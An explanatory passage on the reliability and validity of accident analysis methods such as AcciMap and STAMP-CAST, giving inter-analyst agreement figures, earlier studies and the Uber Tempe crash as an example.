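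| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts | Different analysts: placing causes | Different analysts: linking or classifying causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| AcciNet | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

(The first column of figures gives averages and the others give medians.)

No method came close to 0.80, even when analysts repeated their own work. Agreement was weakest on AcciMap's links, with two analysts typically sharing only about a quarter of them. This is a serious problem because AcciMap's main attraction is that it shows how decisions at different levels affect one another. The links in an AcciMap are therefore best read as one analyst's hypotheses.

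STAMP-CAST gave more consistent results across analysts, and the researchers suggest it for people who work alone or in small teams. But its task was also easier, because participants had only 17 causes to place and the researchers had already drawn the control structure. AcciMap had 37 causes, which make 666 possible pairs to link. In a real CAST investigation, analysts would have to draw the control structure themselves and might disagree about that too.

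Most participants were new to the methods. Only eight rated their expertise in AcciMap as medium or high, and only two did so for STAMP-CAST, so more practice might improve agreement. But finding the causes is a large part of an investigation, so the study may make the methods look more reliable than they are in practice. It also did not test whether the analysts would have recommended the same remedies. Analysts who drew different arrows could still agree, for example, that a test car needs a second operator.

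*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* found only three earlier studies of how consistent or accurate systems-based methods are. Goncalves Filho and colleagues (2019) compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The analysts' lists of causes overlapped by 65% when made using STAMP-CAST and by 38% when made using AcciMap. Igene and colleagues (2022) had three teams apply AcciMap to a healthcare case, and the teams drew 15, 21 and 31 links. They agreed more about the people and processes directly involved than about the organization. If this pattern is general, findings about the organization's role in an accident depend more on who does the analysis than findings about other performers do.

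These figures do not apply to HFACS, STPA or FRAM. HFACS has a fixed set of categories, which should make agreement easier. An analyst using STPA or FRAM must decide which controllers or functions to include, so two analysts can differ before either has identified a hazard. In 2019 Stanton and colleagues rated the evidence of reliability as high for fault trees and medium for HFACS and AcciMap, but did not rate it for FRAM or STAMP-CAST.

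### Agreement is not accuracy

Analysts can agree and still be wrong. Two analysts who relied on the early news stories would have wrongly agreed that the road in Tempe was unlit. Researchers therefore also test *validity*, which is how well the results match an outside standard.

The third earlier study, by Hulme and colleagues (2021), compared practitioners' analyses with those of experts and found only a weak to moderate correlation for all three methods. In the *Sewol* study, the causes that analysts found with AcciMap and with STAMP-CAST overlapped by as little as 8%. The choice of method can therefore change the explanation considerably, although both sets of causes may be correct, since two methods can lead analysts to different real causes.

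Software might make analyses more consistent. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* suggests that language models could propose links for analysts to consider, an idea it describes as untested. Agreement between several runs of the same model would not show that the links are accurate, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. A better test would give the model an accident report with some of the established causes removed, and count how many it recovers and how many false ones it adds. The accident should be too recent to be in the model's training data.

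The most demanding test of a method is whether it reveals hazards before they cause harm. None of these studies attempted this, because all started from accidents that had already happened. Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows why this test matters. According to the NTSB, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test vehicle. An analyst who relied on this record would have worried mostly about rear-end collisions. An analyst using STPA would probably have listed "the system does not brake when a pedestrian is in its path" early, but might never have discovered that the software was discarding the pedestrian's history.

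A fair test would have analysts record the hazards and causes they identify before a system enters service, then compare these records with the system's later accidents and near misses. It would also need to count predicted hazards that never occurred, since otherwise the analyst with the longest list would score best. The test would still be imperfect, because listing a hazard may lead someone to fix the design and prevent it.
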